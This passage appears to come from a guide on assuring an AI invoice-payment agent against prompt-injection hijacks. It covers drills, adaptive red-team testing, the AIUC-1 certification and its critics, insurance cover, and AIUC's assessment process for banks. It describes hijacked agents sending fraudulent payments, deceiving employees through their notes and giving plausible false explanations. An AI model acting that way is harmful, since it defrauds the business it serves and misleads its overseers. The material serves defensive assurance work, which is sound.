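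A drill tests the fourth part of the claim, which depends more on people than on software. The company could have a tester send forbidden requests from the agent's account, then measure how long staff take to notice, revoke the agent's credentials and cancel any pending payments. It should hold some drills when the agent's usual engineer is away, since Nomad's engineers had to shut down their bridge by exchanging code from a plane. A drill may also show that the worst-case loss was miscalculated. If the agent works at weekends, a hijack that begins on Saturday could continue until the end of Tuesday without breaking the promise of two working days, and the worst case would be £320,000.

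#### Attacking the whole system, and testing it again

Adaptive attacks are still worth running because they can uncover routes missing from the inventory. The attackers should target the agent as the company runs it, with its filters, tools and approval screens, and should try to break the stated limits, since merely making the model write something odd does not breach the claim. The file should record how many scenarios they tried and how long they had, and should include the attacks that partly worked.

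After a model update, the company can skip its tests of the payment limits, but it should repeat the attacks that try to deceive employees through the agent's notes. After a change to the payment system, it should repeat the tests of the payment limits and can skip those attacks. To know when the model has changed, the company should require the vendor by contract to announce updates in advance. It should also log which model answered each request, since a provider may send some requests to an older model.

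Finally, the finance director signs a page that states the worst case of £160,000, the expected yearly loss, the exclusions, the agent's tools and an expiry date.

### A weak file that looks complete

Another company might have a 300-page file on its own invoice agent, with a document under every heading. An auditor who read it carefully could find the following:

- A recent certificate covers the vendor's customer-service agent, which runs on a different system.
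- The vendor's test report lists no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but all of them concern web browsing.
- A security policy forbids the agent to change bank details. The company enforces it with a sentence in the system prompt.
- The logs go back a year but use session numbers, and one session may include 40 invoices.
- Staff approved every payment on time, usually within four seconds.
- The incident plan names an engineer who has left.
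- The head of accounts payable signed the risk acceptance six weeks before the agent gained the ability to upload batches of payments.

Nobody could work out from the file how much a hijacked agent could pay out before someone had to intervene, even though the file contains every required document and all of them are genuine. A much shorter file could be stronger if it contained only the four-part claim, the list of permissions, the results of trying to break each limit and the signed acceptance.

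### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The closest thing to a ready-made evidence file is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. In October, AIUC joined the AICPA in a certification that, as Bramwell reported, the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

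The July 2026 text of the standard accompanies AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation. The standard calls for third-party adversarial testing at least quarterly, including prompt injection and simulated malicious tool use. Companies should assign an owner and a deadline to each weakness found. A separate quarterly test checks whether the agent can be made to take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. Companies should also restrict agents to approved tools, check the details of each tool call and cap transactions.

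These requirements fit the invoice agent well, but they let the company set the most important numbers. The text sets no maximum attack success rate and no size for the transaction cap, so a cap of £5m would meet the requirement. It also lists human approval for sensitive actions, records of an agent's full chain of actions and tamper-evident logs as measures companies *may* take, not ones they should take. A vendor could therefore meet the recommendations on logging and still be unable to connect a payment to the email that caused it.

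A quarter is also a long time in this field, since Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks. AIUC-1 partly addresses this by having a named person approve changes such as a new model, the removal of a safeguard, or anything that shifts test results by 10 per cent or more. It also calls for internal tests before such changes take effect. Companies' plans for security breaches should name someone to lead the response and provide a way to freeze the system, but the standard has no provision for rehearsing those plans.

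#### Who holds a certificate

Certified companies include several that sell software to accountants. Bramwell (2026), in *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*, reported in May that the audit firm Schellman had assessed Fieldguide's agents, which help with audit and advisory work. In August, KPMG (2026) announced that aIQ Capture, one of its AI products, had been certified after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for prompt injection. The software company Intercom says it was one of the first to be certified. BlackLine's platform is the closest match to the invoice agent. The company said in November that it was the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

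The number of tests an agent has undergone is little evidence of control by itself. Sensiba is provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, so it has an interest in promoting the standard. It describes a process in which an auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs before the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. For a company that relies on hard limits, inspecting the actual configuration is more valuable than the prompt testing because it can reveal a missing payment cap.

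According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide on a certified vendor's site, a company that passes receives a certificate, a full audit report with test results, and a badge for its website. Customers should ask to see the report, because it is the only one of the three that can show whether the auditor examined the agent they are buying.

#### Who sets the test

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

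AIUC's founders reply that an insurer has a reason to be strict because it loses money when a certified agent fails. This is a serious argument, since an ordinary certifier lacks that incentive, but it works only if AIUC bears a substantial part of the losses. An insurer can also limit its losses through policy exclusions, which would do nothing for the customer. Years may pass before claims reveal that the tests were too easy, especially if the losses come from a rare attack that works on many agents at once. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading of independence would give the top grade to an auditor appointed and paid by an insurer, but under AIUC-1 the vendor still chooses the auditor.

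Zeltser nevertheless considers the report useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents. He advises customers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### What insurance adds

In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced it was the first company with an active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers the AI voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers use for tasks such as support, sales and scheduling. This shows that an insurer will cover some agents, but the owner of an agent that makes payments cannot assume that similar cover is available, or that a vendor's policy would reimburse a customer.

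The company should check how its existing insurance policies would apply to a specific hijack. A crime policy may cover the deception of an employee but not of software. A cyber policy may require a break-in, but here the attacker only sent an email, and the agent used access the company had given it. If the policy depends on certain controls, such as phoning suppliers, the insurer could refuse the claim because of a skipped call. The company should ask the insurer about these points in writing, and also ask whether an attack that spreads across several agents counts as one loss or many.

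The company could reasonably bear a £5,000 theft itself and insure against the £160,000 case. An insurer would find that risk easier to price because the payment system caps the loss. The company would still need the evidence file, because the insurer would want to see most of it before offering cover.

### The process AIUC proposed for banks

In its July submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed a process of up to four steps for uses of AI that a financial institution considers material or high-risk. First, the team that runs the agent sets out what the agent does, its controls, its test results and the remaining risk. A separate risk team then challenges that assessment, including the choice of tests and thresholds. Internal audit examines whether the controls are suitably designed and work in practice. An outside assessor joins if the institution lacks the expertise, independence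 or access to evidence, or if the stakes are high enough.

The process ends with a written conclusion about one deployment. It identifies the system, its operating limits, the evidence, the weaknesses found, the remaining risk, the person accountable for the decision, and the changes that would require another assessment. These include new tools, new permissions, and changes in the threat. If a researcher published an attack that defeated the invoice agent's model, the company would have to reconsider its evidence even if its own system had not changed.

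AIUC also wants institutions to rely on records of what an agent did, such as its tool calls, permissions and approvals, rather than on the model's written reasoning, because that reasoning may not match the steps the model took. This is especially sensible for prompt injection, since a hijacked agent might produce a plausible explanation for a fraudulent payment.

AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assessments and would probably sell more services if the Board adopted the proposal. Some of its advice goes against that interest. It says that a vendor's certificate does not show that a particular deployment has suitable controls, that the institution remains accountable, and that relying on a few assessors could create shared false confidence. Its conditions for hiring an outside assessor warrant more scepticism because they include any system with substantial autonomy or authority.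 Almost every agent that makes payments could qualify, including one whose limits an internal auditor could test in a week.

The proposal is a good outline for an evidence file, though it would be stronger if it required each team to state beforehand which findings would lead the team to withdraw the agent. It mentions acceptance criteria for tests, but a company could choose criteria its agent was certain to meet.

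### Does such a file only reward paperwork?

Assurance cases have failed before. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that people had treated it as a paper exercise because they assumed the aircraft was already safe. A company that has bought an expensive agent and promised its board savings may likewise collect documents to support a decision it has already made.

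The best protection is to give someone a reason to disprove the claim. The company could offer a tester with no stake in the project a bonus for breaking one of the four limits. It should write down what counts as failure before the tests begin. An auditor should choose samples from sources that the project team does not control, such as the bank statement, and should ask what the company changed because of the evidence. If a year of testing has never led the company to delay a release or tighten a limit, the tests were probably too easy. AIUC similarly asked the Financial Stability Board to publish an example of an agent that an institution had restricted, delayed or rejected.

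Some paperwork is also useful. Guda and colleagues found the outdated policy and untraceable logs because auditors compared records with what the system was supposed to do. Even a clever attack on the model might not have revealed either fault.

The amount spent on gathering evidence should depend on the possible loss. In the earlier estimate, a £5,000 cap on each hijack reduced the invoice agent's expected loss to £2,000 a year, so a £30,000 yearly programme of adaptive attacks would cost 15 times as much as the losses it was meant to prevent. A small company could reasonably test the cap, check the permissions, hold a drill and leave out most of the rest. If it later raised the cap to £400,000, it would need much more evidence.

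The objection remains strong for agents without hard limits, such as one that browses the web and advises customers on investments. The company that owns such an agent has no payment cap to test, so it must rely mostly on the results of test attacks and on reviewers' judgement. More documents would not make that evidence much stronger, and the company might do better to narrow what the agent may advise on.
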